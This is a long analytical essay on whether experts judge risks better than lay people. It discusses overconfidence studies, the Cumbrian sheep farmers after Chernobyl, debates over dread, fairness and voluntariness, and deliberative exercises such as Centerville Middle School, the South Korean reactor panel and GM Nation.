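One experiment used a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes, for a car that wouldn't start. Students who saw the full diagram, with six main branches, put 7.8 per cent of failures down to "all other problems". Another group saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. "All other problems" now had to cover the missing branches, so its share should have risen to 46.8 per cent, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience were almost as bad at noticing what was missing.

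Engineers used fault trees to estimate the chance of a nuclear reactor accident, and they could overlook a pipe just as an experienced mechanic can overlook the ignition system.

In the second example, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers, who specialise in soil and foundations, predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay under it gave way. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the ranges had been well judged and the engineers' errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128. But this is a single case, and because all seven were judging the same embankment, one unexpected property of the clay could have made them all wrong.

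Lay people are overconfident too. When participants in the causes-of-death research gave odds of 100 to 1 that they had picked the more common cause, they were right 73 per cent of the time. At odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90 per cent of the time.

Overconfidence does the most damage when the estimated probability is tiny. John Holdren, a physicist and critic of nuclear power whom Slovic and colleagues quote, argued in 1976 that reactors are so complicated that the chance of a serious mistake in the safety analysis makes the calculated probability meaningless. Suppose an analysis puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the analysts missed something and the real figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then

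0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about 1 in 91,000, eleven times the calculated figure. Almost all of the risk now comes from the possibility that the experts are wrong. The numbers here are invented, and the argument doesn't show that lay fears were accurate, but it does show that a sceptical public could have had a point without knowing any engineering.

*Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) describes an earlier review by Bolger and Wright that found six studies in which experts performed well and nine in which they performed badly. The review suggested that experts do well only when the task resembles their normal work and they can learn from good data or regular feedback on their past judgments. Weather forecasters, who predict rain every day and see whether it rains, meet both conditions and are very good at judging probabilities. Blackjack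 dealers see thousands of hands a week but have no reason to keep track of them, and in one study they judged the frequency of different hands no better than anyone else.

Someone who estimates the chance of a reactor meltdown gets almost no feedback. On this account, we should expect that person to know a great deal about reactors but to estimate the risk not much better than a well-read outsider would.

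### Nine studies and fifteen experts

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, examined the nine studies that had compared experts with the public. They found little good evidence that experts judge risks differently from lay people, or that they judge them more accurately. Experts' greater accuracy had been widely accepted by the 1990s.

Few of the studies checked accuracy at all, which makes the second conclusion less surprising. Wright and colleagues say that the common view is based on a single study, the one in which experts' ratings correlated .92 with annual deaths. Its 15 experts rated everything from mountain climbing to spray cans, and they are very unlikely to have been specialists in all of it. The researchers also had not made clear to the lay groups that their ratings would be compared with death statistics. The experts in this study rated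 26 of the 30 activities as *more* risky than the lay groups did, whereas experts in most of the other studies saw less risk than the public.

The first conclusion seems harder to accept, since most of the nine studies did report large differences. Rowe and Wright objected that the experts and lay people also differed in other traits known to affect risk judgments, including age, sex, education, income and culture. None of the studies had matched the two groups on these traits, and some gave hardly any details about the participants. In a later Dutch study of the millennium bug, which Thomson and colleagues describe, 93 per cent of the computer experts were men and 88 per cent were highly educated, against 63 and 41 per cent of the lay group. The experts were also ten years younger on average.

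*Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reported a survey of about 1,500 Americans. White men consistently rated hazards as less risky than white women and non-white people of either sex did, a pattern researchers call the white male effect. Most of the gap came from roughly 30 per cent of the white men, who thought the risks were very low. They tended to be better educated, richer and more conservative than other people, and to trust institutions more.

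Many nuclear engineers in the 1970s would fit that description. If a study compares a mostly white, male group of experts with a mixed public, the experts will probably seem less worried even if their training has no effect on their judgment. One way to avoid this problem is to compare people within the same profession. Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic did so in 1997 and found that women scientists saw nuclear technology as riskier than their male colleagues did, so scientific training doesn't remove the difference.

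We can't credit a gap between experts and the public to the experts' knowledge until we know how much of it comes from other characteristics of the experts. These findings also don't show whether the calmer people or the more worried ones were right. The review found only weak evidence that experts are more accurate, but nobody had yet run a good test, so experts could still be more accurate than the public.

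### Underwriters and pilots

*An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) compared the accuracy of life underwriters, who decide whether an insurer should cover an applicant and on what terms, with that of university students. Both groups judged how many people die from various causes and how likely each event is to kill someone it happens to. They gave direct estimates first and then compared the causes in pairs. The chief underwriter said that judging how likely an event is to kill captured the essence of his daily work, so the test gave the experts a fair chance.

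According to Wright and colleagues, both groups put the causes of death in roughly the right order, and both gave direct estimates that were too high. The students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. In the paired comparisons, the underwriters were not significantly better at picking the deadlier cause, but were significantly better at estimating how many times deadlier it was. Both groups still underestimated the differences between causes, as the students had in 1978.

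Professional experience helped, though less than one might expect, probably because underwriters rarely find out whether they were right. An applicant may die 20 years into a 25-year policy, long after the firm has trained its junior underwriters by checking whether they agree with the senior ones. That teaches them to be consistent with their colleagues, which is a different skill from being accurate. The comparison was with students, so it doesn't show how underwriters would do against the public as a whole.

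Helicopter pilots get better feedback. In the Turkish army, a committee investigates every accident and sends its report to all units, and the pilots discuss it. Thomson and colleagues compared 36 experienced pilots, who had flown an average of 2,412 hours, with 28 trainees, who had flown an average of 55. All were Turkish men who had attended the same military academy, so differences in sex, nationality and education couldn't explain the results. Each rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident, such as bird strikes and hydraulic failure, from 0 to 100.

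The experienced pilots' ratings were closer to how often the incidents happened. The two groups differed significantly on five of the 13 incidents, and the trainees were more worried about all five. This is the best evidence in the literature that experience itself makes judgments of risk more accurate, and it comes from a job where people can learn from past accidents.

The pilot study has two limitations. The researchers could not match the groups on age, and the experienced pilots were about 11 years older on average. Participants also rated how *risky* each incident was, so a trainee who sensibly gave a high rating to a rare but probably fatal incident would look inaccurate when compared with a list of frequencies. The 1979 comparison had the same ambiguity. The pilots with the most flying hours were also more inclined to choose the dangerous option in hypothetical scenarios, and Thomson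 and colleagues suggest that their skill may have made them overconfident.

### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

Researchers chose the questions in all these tests, but lay people can also know facts that no researcher or official thought to ask about. The best-known example comes from Cumbria, in north-west England, where heavy rain washed radioactive caesium out of the air after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, interviewed sheep farmers there and told their story in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992).

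The government first said there was nothing to worry about. In June it suddenly banned the farmers from moving or selling their sheep, but only for three weeks, because its scientists expected the caesium in the animals to fall quickly. It didn't, and the government extended the ban indefinitely. Some farms in Cumbria remained under restrictions until 2012.

The scientists had based their forecast on how caesium behaves in clay soils, which bind it so tightly that plants take up very little. The soil on the Cumbrian hills is acidic and peaty, so the caesium stayed mobile and kept passing into the grass and then the sheep. The scientists made this serious error with great confidence, but it doesn't show that the farmers knew better, because they had not worked out the chemistry either.

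The farmers did know about sheep and hill farming. Officials advised them to hold their lambs back from market until the contamination fell. The farmers replied that they had only a little good grass in the valleys, and that extra lambs would eat what the flock needed later. One official suggested feeding the sheep on straw, which the farmers found ridiculous. To test whether bentonite, a clay mineral, would stop sheep absorbing caesium, the scientists spread different amounts on fenced plots of hillside and put sheep in them. The farmers warned that animals used to roaming the open hills would do badly in pens. According to Wynne, the scientists later abandoned the experiment for that reason.

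The farmers and scientists also disagreed about where the caesium came from. Many farmers suspected Sellafield, the nearby nuclear site, where a reactor then called Windscale had caught fire in 1957. The scientists said they could recognise the Chernobyl fallout by its mixture of two forms of caesium, one of which decays much faster than the other. Wynne reports that later measurements traced only about half of the caesium to Chernobyl and the rest to older sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were right that much of the contamination was older, but this didn't prove that Sellafield was the source of all of it.

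The main criticism of Wynne's account is that it treats the farmers as lay people. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued that the farmers were experts on sheep who had no certificates, and that calling their knowledge "lay expertise" could suggest that anyone's opinion would have been just as useful.

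## Do dread, control and fairness express values or just fear?

The farmers' warning about penned sheep was a claim of fact, and the experiment on the hillside confirmed it. Some disputes between experts and the public are harder to classify. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared its experts' views of health risks with the public's. According to *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001), the public's top five worries included radioactive waste, radiation from nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites, none of which the experts considered a high concern. The public ranked indoor air pollution and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, at the bottom, though the experts rated both as high.

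Fischhoff gives several possible reasons for a gap like this. The two sides may mean different things by "risk". Experts seem to mean yearly deaths, and lay people an "amalgam" of deaths and other features, such as fairness. Or they may be solving different problems, because people accept options that carry risks, not risks on their own. Nuclear power might seem acceptable to someone comparing it with other ways of generating electricity, but not to someone who thinks the country could use less electricity.

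They may also disagree about what is feasible. A campaigner might know that cars will kill far more people than reactors and still fight only reactors, because she thinks the nuclear industry is weak enough to beat. People may ignore radon because it comes out of the ground and they think nobody can do anything about it. Finally, the two sides may see the facts differently. Fischhoff finds it hard to justify using the public's view of the facts when lay people have no source of information except the experts.

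He also warns officials against guessing how well people understand an issue. If they overestimate people's understanding, they may withhold information people need, and if they underestimate it, they may refuse to listen to them.

### Anna, Ben and Carla

Rival rationality is the claim that lay people reason about risk by a different and legitimate standard, not merely a worse one. It depends mostly on Fischhoff's point about language. One can write it as a weighted sum:

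perceived risk = D + w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₃C₃ + …

D is expected deaths per year, each C is a hazard's score on some characteristic, such as unfairness, and each w is the weight a person gives that characteristic. Someone who cares only about deaths sets every w to zero. In *Risk Perceptions*, Bostrom describes a well-known version of this formula in which perceived risk is the sum of "hazard" (the probability and size of the harm) and "outrage" (everything else).

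In an invented example, mountaineering kills 100 people a year, all of whom chose to climb. A chemical plant is expected to kill 40 neighbours a year, none of whom benefit from it. Everyone agrees that mountaineering scores 0 and the plant scores 5 on a scale of unfairness from 0 to 5.

| | Weight on unfairness | Rating of mountaineering | Rating of the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 100 | 40 |
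| Ben | 20 | 100 | 40 + 20 × 5 = 140 |

Anna and Ben agree on all the facts but rank the hazards differently, so giving Ben more facts about deaths wouldn't change his mind. But suppose Carla cares only about deaths and wrongly believes that the plant kills 140 people a year. Her ratings are the same as Ben's, so we can't tell from the ratings alone that Ben is expressing a value and Carla is making a mistake.

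Ben's weight is also an exchange rate. If a government could eliminate only one of the hazards, Ben would choose the plant, and 60 more people would die each year than under Anna's choice. He may be willing to defend that trade-off, but someone who circles a high number on a questionnaire may never have considered it.

A simple sum also has the odd consequence that Ben would still rate the plant at 100 if it killed nobody. If he objects to people *dying* unfairly, the weight should multiply the deaths instead. That gives 40 × (1 + 0.5 × 5), which is also 140 but falls to zero if there are no deaths.

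### Who wrote the list?

The psychologists gave people ready-made scales for dread, control and other features. Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that we learn much from finding that the hazards people fear most also score worst on a list of bad features. He also points to rankings that the features don't seem to explain. In the study of 90 hazards, people ranked pesticides 7th and X-rays 30th. They ranked smoking 9th and marijuana 85th, though smoking is about as voluntary. Sunstein suspects that people simply thought smoking killed many users and marijuana few.

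In *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, Margolis notes that when people are asked why they worry about some chemical, they first reply that it is dangerous, meaning that it kills people or gives them cancer. Yet Vincent Covello's list of 19 influences on public concern, compiled from the psychometric work, omits expected harm. Margolis finds it bizarre to suppose that all 19 do more than danger itself to make people feel endangered.

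This is a fair complaint about Covello's list, but the weighted sum includes deaths, so it can account for smoking and marijuana. Those cases show only that D has a large effect on the ratings. Bostrom cites a 1981 study by von Winterfeldt and colleagues that similarly found that the probability of death was a primary influence on intuitive ratings of risk, though catastrophic potential affected lay ratings too. The early ratings of nuclear power showed that mistaken death tolls can't be the whole explanation either.

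Volunteered reasons are not always better evidence either. Sunstein describes an experiment in which people chose between two identical items of clothing. Most took the one on a particular side, then explained that its texture or colour was superior. He uses this to question whether the qualitative characteristics drive people's ratings, but it gives equal cause to doubt the reasons people offer unprompted.

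### Does the fear come first?

A person who already fears a chemical may describe it as uncontrollable and a threat to children because of that fear. A correlation between these descriptions and perceived risk therefore doesn't show which causes the other. Margolis gives the example of a truck carrying low-level nuclear waste that took a wrong turn in New York in 1986 and got stuck under an overpass. Nobody was hurt and nothing leaked, but the accident got intense local coverage, which almost no other cargo would have drawn. In this case existing fear produced the publicity, which then added to the fear.

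Sunstein thinks "voluntariness" is especially easy to stretch. People call driving voluntary, although most of them have no practical alternative and nobody agrees to share the road with drunk drivers. They call pesticide residues involuntary, although he notes that many people can and do buy food without them. If voluntariness means whatever people perceive as voluntary, it can justify almost any reaction. Fischhoff reports that experts as well as lay people disagree considerably about how voluntary the risks of antibiotics, handguns and air travel are. A flight may be voluntary for a tourist but not for someone whose job requires it.

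The best reply is that experts in the 1979 comparison described nuclear power much as lay people did but rated its risk far lower. If fear alone produced those descriptions, people without the fear shouldn't have given them. So the descriptions probably reflect something about nuclear power, though this doesn't prove that the qualities they describe caused the public's fear.

Later studies weaken the contrast between experts and lay people. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, reports that surveyed specialists in a particular hazard, such as nuclear waste, made risk judgments similar in structure to the public's. They rated risks much lower than the public did only in their own area of responsibility. Nuclear experts, for example, rated radon about as risky as the public did. If that is right, experts may also care about more than deaths.

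### Is "dread" another word for fear?

Dread is the characteristic most open to the charge of circularity. Sunstein suspects that calling a risk "dread" is just a way of saying that people fear it, in which case dread can't explain the fear. Margolis compares citing dread to studying 18 causes of divorce, finding that they don't explain enough, and adding "unhappy home" as a nineteenth. Sjöberg thinks dread is probably a consequence of perceived risk, not a cause.

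Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, tested part of this question. They took average ratings from the 90-hazard study, dropped six items such as terrorism and warfare, and examined which beliefs about a hazard predicted its *dread* score and which predicted its *risk* score. If the two words mean the same thing, the same beliefs should predict both scores.

They used multiple regression, which estimates the effect of each belief while holding the others fixed. A coefficient of .50 means that when a hazard scores one standard deviation higher on that belief, its predicted rating is half a standard deviation higher.

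| Belief about the hazard | Effect on dread | Effect on perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens future generations | .57 | .77 |
| Expected deaths in an average year | .05 | .37 |
| Acts immediately | .37 | .28 |
| Could kill many people at once | .21 | −.10 |
| Gives personal pleasure | −.38 | −.19 |
| Brings economic benefits | −.28 | −.14 |

Expected deaths strongly predicted perceived risk but had almost no effect on dread. (The .05, like the −.10 for catastrophe, is too small to distinguish from zero.) Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that making a technology statistically safer may do little to reduce dread, which may be too strong. When they simplified the rating scales to three levels as a check, expected deaths did predict dread, with a coefficient of .23, but still predicted perceived risk more strongly, with a coefficient of .62.

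Dread and perceived risk are therefore not synonyms, which answers the simplest version of the objection. But this doesn't show that dread is a value, because people might dread a hazard for good reasons, bad reasons, or no reason they could give.

The regressions also fit poorly with some popular claims about the other characteristics. Voluntariness predicted dread on its own but had almost no effect once the other beliefs were in the equation, so Gregory and Mendelsohn suggest that it may stand in for fairness or personal benefit. Newness had no clear effect. Unfairness had a modest effect (.25 on dread and .18 on perceived risk), but only with the simplified scales.

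Threat to future generations was the strongest predictor of both ratings. This might express a value, but it might also just reflect a wish to count every death, since a count of deaths in an average year leaves out people who will die a century from now.

### The asbestos in New York's schools

Margolis's own explanation is that people often notice a danger without noticing what they would lose by avoiding it. He sorts situations by which of the two is "on-screen", meaning that a person is alert to it.

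| | Benefit on-screen | Benefit off-screen |
|---|---|---|
| Danger on-screen | Weighs one against the other | "Better safe than sorry" |
| Danger off-screen | "Waste not, want not" | Indifference |

He argues that experts are used to seeing both sides. Lay people facing a remote risk of cancer are often in the top right-hand cell, because most people know somebody who died of cancer but few can picture how else a government department could have spent a million dollars.

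Margolis's best-known example, which Sunstein retells, is the removal of asbestos from New York's schools. Parents demanded it, although experts thought the risk was very small. When it turned out that the work would keep schools closed for weeks, parents turned against it, though they had learned nothing new about asbestos. In a similar case that Margolis cites, public pressure on Congress blocked a ban on saccharin, which regulators had to treat as a cause of cancer under the usual standards.

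The parents' change of mind is good evidence that people overlook the drawbacks of removing a hazard, but weaker evidence about what they mean by risk. It is surprising that a few weeks of inconvenience could overcome a deep objection to imposing asbestos on children. But parents may have thought asbestos just as dreadful as before and decided that removing it wasn't worth the disruption. Fischhoff's point about options applies here, because closing the schools changed what parents were choosing between.

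### When good news about benefits lowers the risk

Finucane and colleagues came closer to testing this in an experiment published in 2000. They started from the finding that people who think a technology is risky usually think it has few benefits, and vice versa. This is odd because people have little reason to put up with something both dangerous and useless, so one might expect them to see risky technologies as more beneficial. They proposed that people use an affect heuristic, judging both risks and benefits from an overall good or bad feeling about the technology.

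If people judge both risk and benefit from the same feeling, changing that feeling should change both judgments. Researchers tested this by giving people information about either the risks or the benefits of a technology and then asking about the other. *Affect, Reason, and Decision Making* (Slovic, 2009) lists nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives as the examples. People who learned of high benefits tended to lower their estimates of the risk, and people who learned of low risk tended to raise their estimates of the benefits. They did this even though the usefulness of food preservatives, for instance, is not evidence about whether they are harmful. In a separate experiment, the link between risk and benefit became stronger when people had to answer quickly, as it should if they were relying on a feeling instead of working out each answer.

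The original correlation between judged risk and judged benefit was −.74, with a wide margin of error (−.92 to −.30). *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a later replication, also found a strong negative relationship across three technologies, in two studies with more stringent analysis. The result fits an explanation based on feelings but doesn't prove it. For instance, people might assume that someone has worked to make a very useful technology safe.

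Gregory and Mendelsohn's regressions support the same view, since hazards that were more pleasurable or profitable got lower risk ratings. They concluded that a risk rating is partly a *net* judgment of whether the hazard leaves people better or worse off. An analyst who treated such ratings as a measure of harm and then subtracted the benefits would count the benefits twice.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer values directly from the ratings. Suppose Ben learns that the chemical plant is very profitable for its distant owners. If he is weighing unfairness, that gives him no reason to lower his rating, and perhaps a reason to raise it. If his rating falls anyway, part of it reflected a general dislike of the plant. Benefits to the *neighbours* would give him a reason to lower his rating, because they would make the arrangement fairer.

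### Averages and individuals

Nearly all the strong correlations in this field come from ratings averaged across people. Averaging removes most individual differences, because one person's unusually high rating of a hazard cancels out another's unusually low one. Sjöberg argues that the patterns therefore look much tidier than any one person's thinking. He says the psychometric characteristics explain about 20 per cent of the variation in perceived risk when individual ratings are used, compared with 60 per cent or more for averaged ratings.

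Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) offer the best reply in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*. Most studies of individuals had both stopped averaging ratings and switched from asking why one hazard gets a higher rating than another to asking why one person gives higher ratings than another. A theory could explain differences between hazards well but differences between people badly. Bronfman and colleagues separated the two changes in a survey in Santiago, Chile, and found that each reduced the explanatory power by a similar amount. So Sjöberg was right that averaging inflates the fit, but comparisons with earlier individual-level studies can exaggerate how much. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) adds that the usual factors may explain individuals' ratings better than researchers had thought.

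If dread is too close to perceived risk to explain it, the same must be true of "specific fear" of the hazard, which is part of Sjöberg's preferred model. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), he reports that specific fear, attitude and general sensitivity to risk together explain well over 30 to 40 per cent of the variation.

He also found that adding a factor for "unnatural risk", the sense that a technology tampers with nature, improves the psychometric model considerably. Some people may think such tampering is wrong even when it harms nobody, which would be a value. Others may believe that natural things are generally safer, which Sunstein regards as a plain mistake.

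### What would people give up?

Rating a risk on a questionnaire doesn't commit people to anything, so it would be more informative to ask how much they would pay, or how many other deaths they would accept, to avoid a dreaded or involuntary death. Sunstein cites evidence that people will pay significantly more to prevent a death from cancer than one from heart disease, and he connects this to dread.

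Suppose someone's willingness to pay suggests that she values preventing a cancer death 30 per cent (an invented figure) more than preventing a death from heart disease. If she does, she should prefer a programme that prevents 80 cancer deaths to one that prevents 100 deaths from heart disease, because 80 × 1.3 is 104. If she refuses once she sees that 20 more people will die, she probably doesn't hold that value, at least not as a principle for public policy. She may want to pay extra to protect herself from cancer without thinking that more strangers should die for the same preference.

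The extra payment could also reflect a wish to avoid a painful death. Sunstein suggests that "dread" is best understood as pain and suffering before death, which can last for months when a person dies slowly of cancer. Wanting to avoid that is reasonable and doesn't require a special way of thinking about risk. He adds that the psychometric data don't confirm that people mean this by "dread".

Sunstein reports that the US EPA, in its analysis of arsenic regulation, included a calculation that raised the monetary value of the risk by 7 per cent to account for involuntariness and lack of control. This was a sensitivity analysis, a check on how far the agency's results depended on an assumption.

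Seven per cent is much smaller than Starr's factor of 1,000, although Starr was measuring something different. It would raise the chemical plant's 40 expected deaths to the equivalent of 42.8, still far below mountaineering's 100. An adjustment of that size can change a decision only when the options are already close. To argue that the public's values justify reversing the experts' priorities, one would need much larger weights and evidence that people would continue to endorse them.

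### The best candidates

Sunstein concedes part of Slovic's case. He calls experts who look only at the number of lives "genuinely obtuse", and thinks it reasonable to give special attention to dangers that are hard to avoid, involve special suffering or mainly threaten children. But he doesn't think this requires a rival kind of rationality. For deciding which disagreements are mistakes, which characteristics people could still care about once they have the facts right matters more than whether we call that concern a rival rationality.

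Of the three, fairness has the strongest claim to express a value rather than just fear. Who bears a risk and who profits from it are questions of fact, but no fact about deaths can settle how much an unfair distribution matters. The moral case for fairness is stronger than the evidence that it drives people's ratings. Fairness also applies to precautions. Margolis points out that we usually think it selfish to demand that others bear large costs to spare us a trivial harm.

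There is a good case that concern about voluntariness expresses values if we divide it, as Sunstein proposes, into whether people know about a risk and how hard it would be to avoid. It is reasonable to think it worse to endanger people who don't know, or who can't afford to move. Rating how "involuntary" a risk is from 1 to 7 is much less useful because people use the word so differently. There is also a good case that concern for future generations and for suffering before death expresses values, though partly because these are real harms that a yearly count of deaths leaves out.

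Concern about catastrophic potential only partly expresses a value, which is the extra weight given to deaths that happen together. Fischhoff warns against taking that weight for granted. Newness hardly counts as a value in its own right. It can be a good reason to doubt D, the estimate of deaths, but not to add something to it.

When people feel in control of a risk, they are often predicting that it is less likely to harm them. Sjöberg found that people usually rate a risk as larger for others than for themselves, especially when they think they can control it. The difference is large for smoking and small for nuclear power. A smoker who feels safer than other smokers because he thinks he can control the risk may be wrong. People can also value deciding for themselves which risks to run, but that is closer to voluntariness.

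Of the three, dread by itself has the weakest claim to express a value. Fear is unpleasant, so reducing it is worth something even when the danger is small. But as Margolis notes, people who dread flying or spiders may decide that their fear is excessive and try to overcome it. Someone who objects to poisoning the neighbours for profit has no similar reason to want to stop objecting.

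## Do lay judgments move towards expert ones when people are given the facts?

Ben and Carla both rated the imaginary chemical plant at 140, but only Carla had the death toll wrong. If both are shown the true toll of 40, Carla's rating should drop to 40 and Ben's should stay where it is. Under the deficit model, members of the public are like Carla, so good information should bring lay judgments into line with expert ones. If some people are like Ben, part of the gap should remain. In a town with equal numbers of each, the average rating would fall from 140 to 90, halfway to the experts' 40.

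Real results are harder to interpret, because the gap between lay and expert judgments can also remain when people don't believe or absorb the information, and it can close when they simply defer to whoever presents it. In some experiments, information has pushed people further apart, which neither view predicts.

### Centerville Middle School

In the 1990s, Fischhoff and other researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed a way for people to rank risks after reading good information about them. To test it, they invented a school, Centerville Middle School, with 22 risks to its pupils' health and safety. Each risk had a summary sheet of a few pages. A table at the front gave the expected deaths and features from the psychometric studies, such as how many people a single accident could kill, how far people can control their exposure and how well scientists understand the hazard. The rest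 of the sheet explained how the harm occurs and what the school was already doing about it.

In its later form, a session has four stages:

1. Participants read the sheets and rank the risks by overall judgment.
2. They say which characteristics matter most to them. The researchers calculate the ranking those answers imply, and participants compare it with their own.
3. Small groups discuss the risks and agree on a joint ranking.
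4. Each person makes a final ranking alone, and can depart from the group's.

Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested the method on 218 professional risk managers rather than members of the public. The rankings participants made by overall judgment were reasonably consistent with the calculated ones. The average correlation between two participants' rankings also rose during the sessions, from .59 to .86.

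Individuals and groups ranked the risks similarly, although Morgan and colleagues report that they did not always agree about which characteristics mattered most. People with different values can still produce the same ranking. Suppose one hazard kills ten people a year and scores 8 for dread, and another kills two and scores 3. Anyone who gives any weight to deaths or dread will rank the first hazard higher. Values affect the order only when a hazard is worse in one respect and better in another. So we can't tell from a shared ranking whether Ben has given up his concern for fairness.

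Laypeople also converged. *Ecological Risk Ranking* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2004) added environmental hazards and had 23 laypeople rank ten of them, using sheets that covered 20 characteristics. The average correlation between participants rose from .39 to .87.

### What 26 people did with 17 characteristics

Those figures show lay people moving towards one another, not necessarily towards the experts. The most detailed lay results come from 2012, when 26 members of the public in Pittsburgh and Santa Monica spent five or six hours ranking ten disasters, accidents and forms of terrorism. They put pandemic influenza, hurricanes and earthquakes at the top and anthrax attacks and cyber-attacks at the bottom. Their ranking had a correlation of .83 with a ranking by expected deaths. The correlations for the lay groups of 1979 were only .50 to .62, but those groups rated different hazards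 and the researchers used a different kind of correlation, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the sheets.

After a day with the statistics, participants still cared about things other than average yearly deaths. Of the 17 characteristics on the sheets, those they found most important included average yearly deaths and severe injuries, but also the greatest number of deaths in a single event, so they were still concerned about catastrophes. About 69 per cent said they had considered individual control, and the same share said they had considered whether a hazard was natural or man-made, but only 39 per cent said they had considered how long harm takes to appear. Delay, scientific understanding and uncertainty ranked last in importance. These are self-reports about a list participants were given, so the worry about ready-made scales applies here too.

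The biggest disagreement was over a terrorist nuclear explosion, which one group ranked first and another sixth. Some participants argued that only a state had ever used a nuclear weapon, and in a war, while others thought that weapons always spread in the end. They disagreed about a fact, the probability of such an explosion. The sheet gave them the best available information but couldn't settle the question, because its estimates of the harm covered a wider range than those for any other hazard.

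Treating these sessions as a test of the deficit model has two problems. First, participants had already read the sheets when they made their first ranking, so nobody measured what they thought beforehand. Second, agreement grew in the later stages, which included the group discussion, and people's final rankings were closer to the group's ranking than to their own first one. Participants said they had felt free to disagree, which is reassuring, but people don't always notice when they are giving way.

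In *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental*, the Carnegie Mellon team (Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck, 2000) described a planned experiment comparing four formats, ranging from short verbal descriptions to full summary sheets. In one format, participants would see only a table of numbers for "Risk A", "Risk B" and so on. If people rank a hazard much higher when they know its name, they must be responding to something that the table leaves out. They also argued that decision makers need both a ranking and a "thick description" of where people agreed, where they didn't and which risks are likely to cause trouble.

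### Radon in Vermont

In *A focus on risk*, Minard describes a project he directed in Vermont, in which a committee of 20 lay citizens spent a year learning about the state's environmental problems. State employees collected the data, outside experts taught three training sessions, and the committee spent a weekend questioning the people who had done the analysis.

In an informal survey, Vermonters had worried most about contaminated drinking water and least about indoor air pollution and radon. The committee put radon and indoor air among the highest risks in the state and drinking water somewhere in the middle. On this point, it ended up agreeing with the EPA's experts.

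This result is about as favourable to the deficit model as one could expect, but it compares two different sets of people. The committee members may have had unusual views before they started, and Minard gives no earlier ranking by them. They also considered more than deaths. They ranked the problems separately for health, ecosystems and quality of life before combining the results, and they had asked the public why each problem seemed serious. People can know the facts about radon and still care about things that a death toll omits.

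Hammitt writes in *Comparative Risk Analysis* that people who review and discuss the evidence in comparative risk projects generally rank risks substantially differently from people in opinion polls. But his own small survey suggests that rankings also depend on how the list divides up the risks. He asked 56 risk professionals and students to sort 24 risks into three equal groups of high, medium and low importance. About 64 per cent rated "pollution to surface waters" high, more than for almost any other risk. The EPA's first national comparison had split water pollution into six types and ranked none of them high. Hammitt suspects that combining the types into one item made the difference, and he sees no principled way to decide how finely to divide a risk.

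His respondents also seemed to weigh deaths more heavily than the public does. Sixty-two per cent put car accidents in the high category, while 4 per cent put airline accidents there. The survey gave them no information, so they relied on what they already knew. Learning about risk may have taught them to give deaths more weight, or people who already do so may be more likely to go into risk analysis.

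### Two half-built reactors

South Korea ran a far more consequential experiment in 2017. President Moon Jae-in had promised to scrap Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two reactors on the south-east coast that were more than a quarter complete. His government instead suspended construction and agreed to follow the advice of a citizens' panel. A committee under a former Supreme Court judge polled about 20,000 people and selected 500 of them for the panel, balanced by age, sex and opinion on the reactors.

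Over about a month, 471 of them completed the process. They had online lectures and a sourcebook with contributions from both sides, and they questioned speakers for and against at a final three-day meeting. Their views changed as follows.

| | First survey | Last survey |
|---|---|---|
| Resume construction | 36.6% | 57.2% |
| Stop construction | 27.6% | 39.4% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | 3.3% |

In the final survey, where everyone had to choose, 59.5 per cent were for resuming the work, and the government restarted it. Newspapers could reasonably describe this as a large swing towards nuclear power after people learned the facts.

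But *both* sides gained support. Among people with an opinion, 57 per cent favoured the reactors in the first survey (36.6 out of 64.2) and 59 per cent in the last (57.2 out of 96.6), so on balance the undecided split in much the same proportion as those who had already decided. The totals hide some real shifts within the panel, such as among people in their twenties, whose support for resuming rose from about 18 per cent to about 57 per cent. Still, the panel as a whole seems to have been forming an opinion more than correcting a mistaken one.

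The panel agreed with the nuclear engineers about finishing the two reactors, but not about the future of the industry. Only about 10 per cent wanted the country to expand nuclear power, and 53 per cent wanted to reduce it. These views are compatible, because the builders had already spent about 1.6 trillion won (roughly $1.4 billion) on the two reactors. The case fits Fischhoff's point that people choose between options, and not between risks on their own.

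Opponents of the reactors complained that researchers on the state's payroll were arguing for the other side, and that people who lived near the site had no guaranteed seats. The exercise took about three months, which is short for a question of this size. No comparison group answered the surveys without deliberating, so some of the change could have come from the national argument in the newspapers at the time.

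### GM Nation

Britain had tried something similar with genetically modified (GM) crops in the summer of 2003, and opinion seemed to move the other way. The government paid for a national debate called *GM Nation?* on whether farmers should grow the crops commercially. Most of it took place in more than 600 open meetings, and the organisers received nearly 37,000 feedback forms. On about 54 per cent of these, people said that GM crops should never be grown in Britain. The government's scientific reviewers judged that the GM foods then on sale were very unlikely to harm anyone's health, but their report came out three days after the debate closed.

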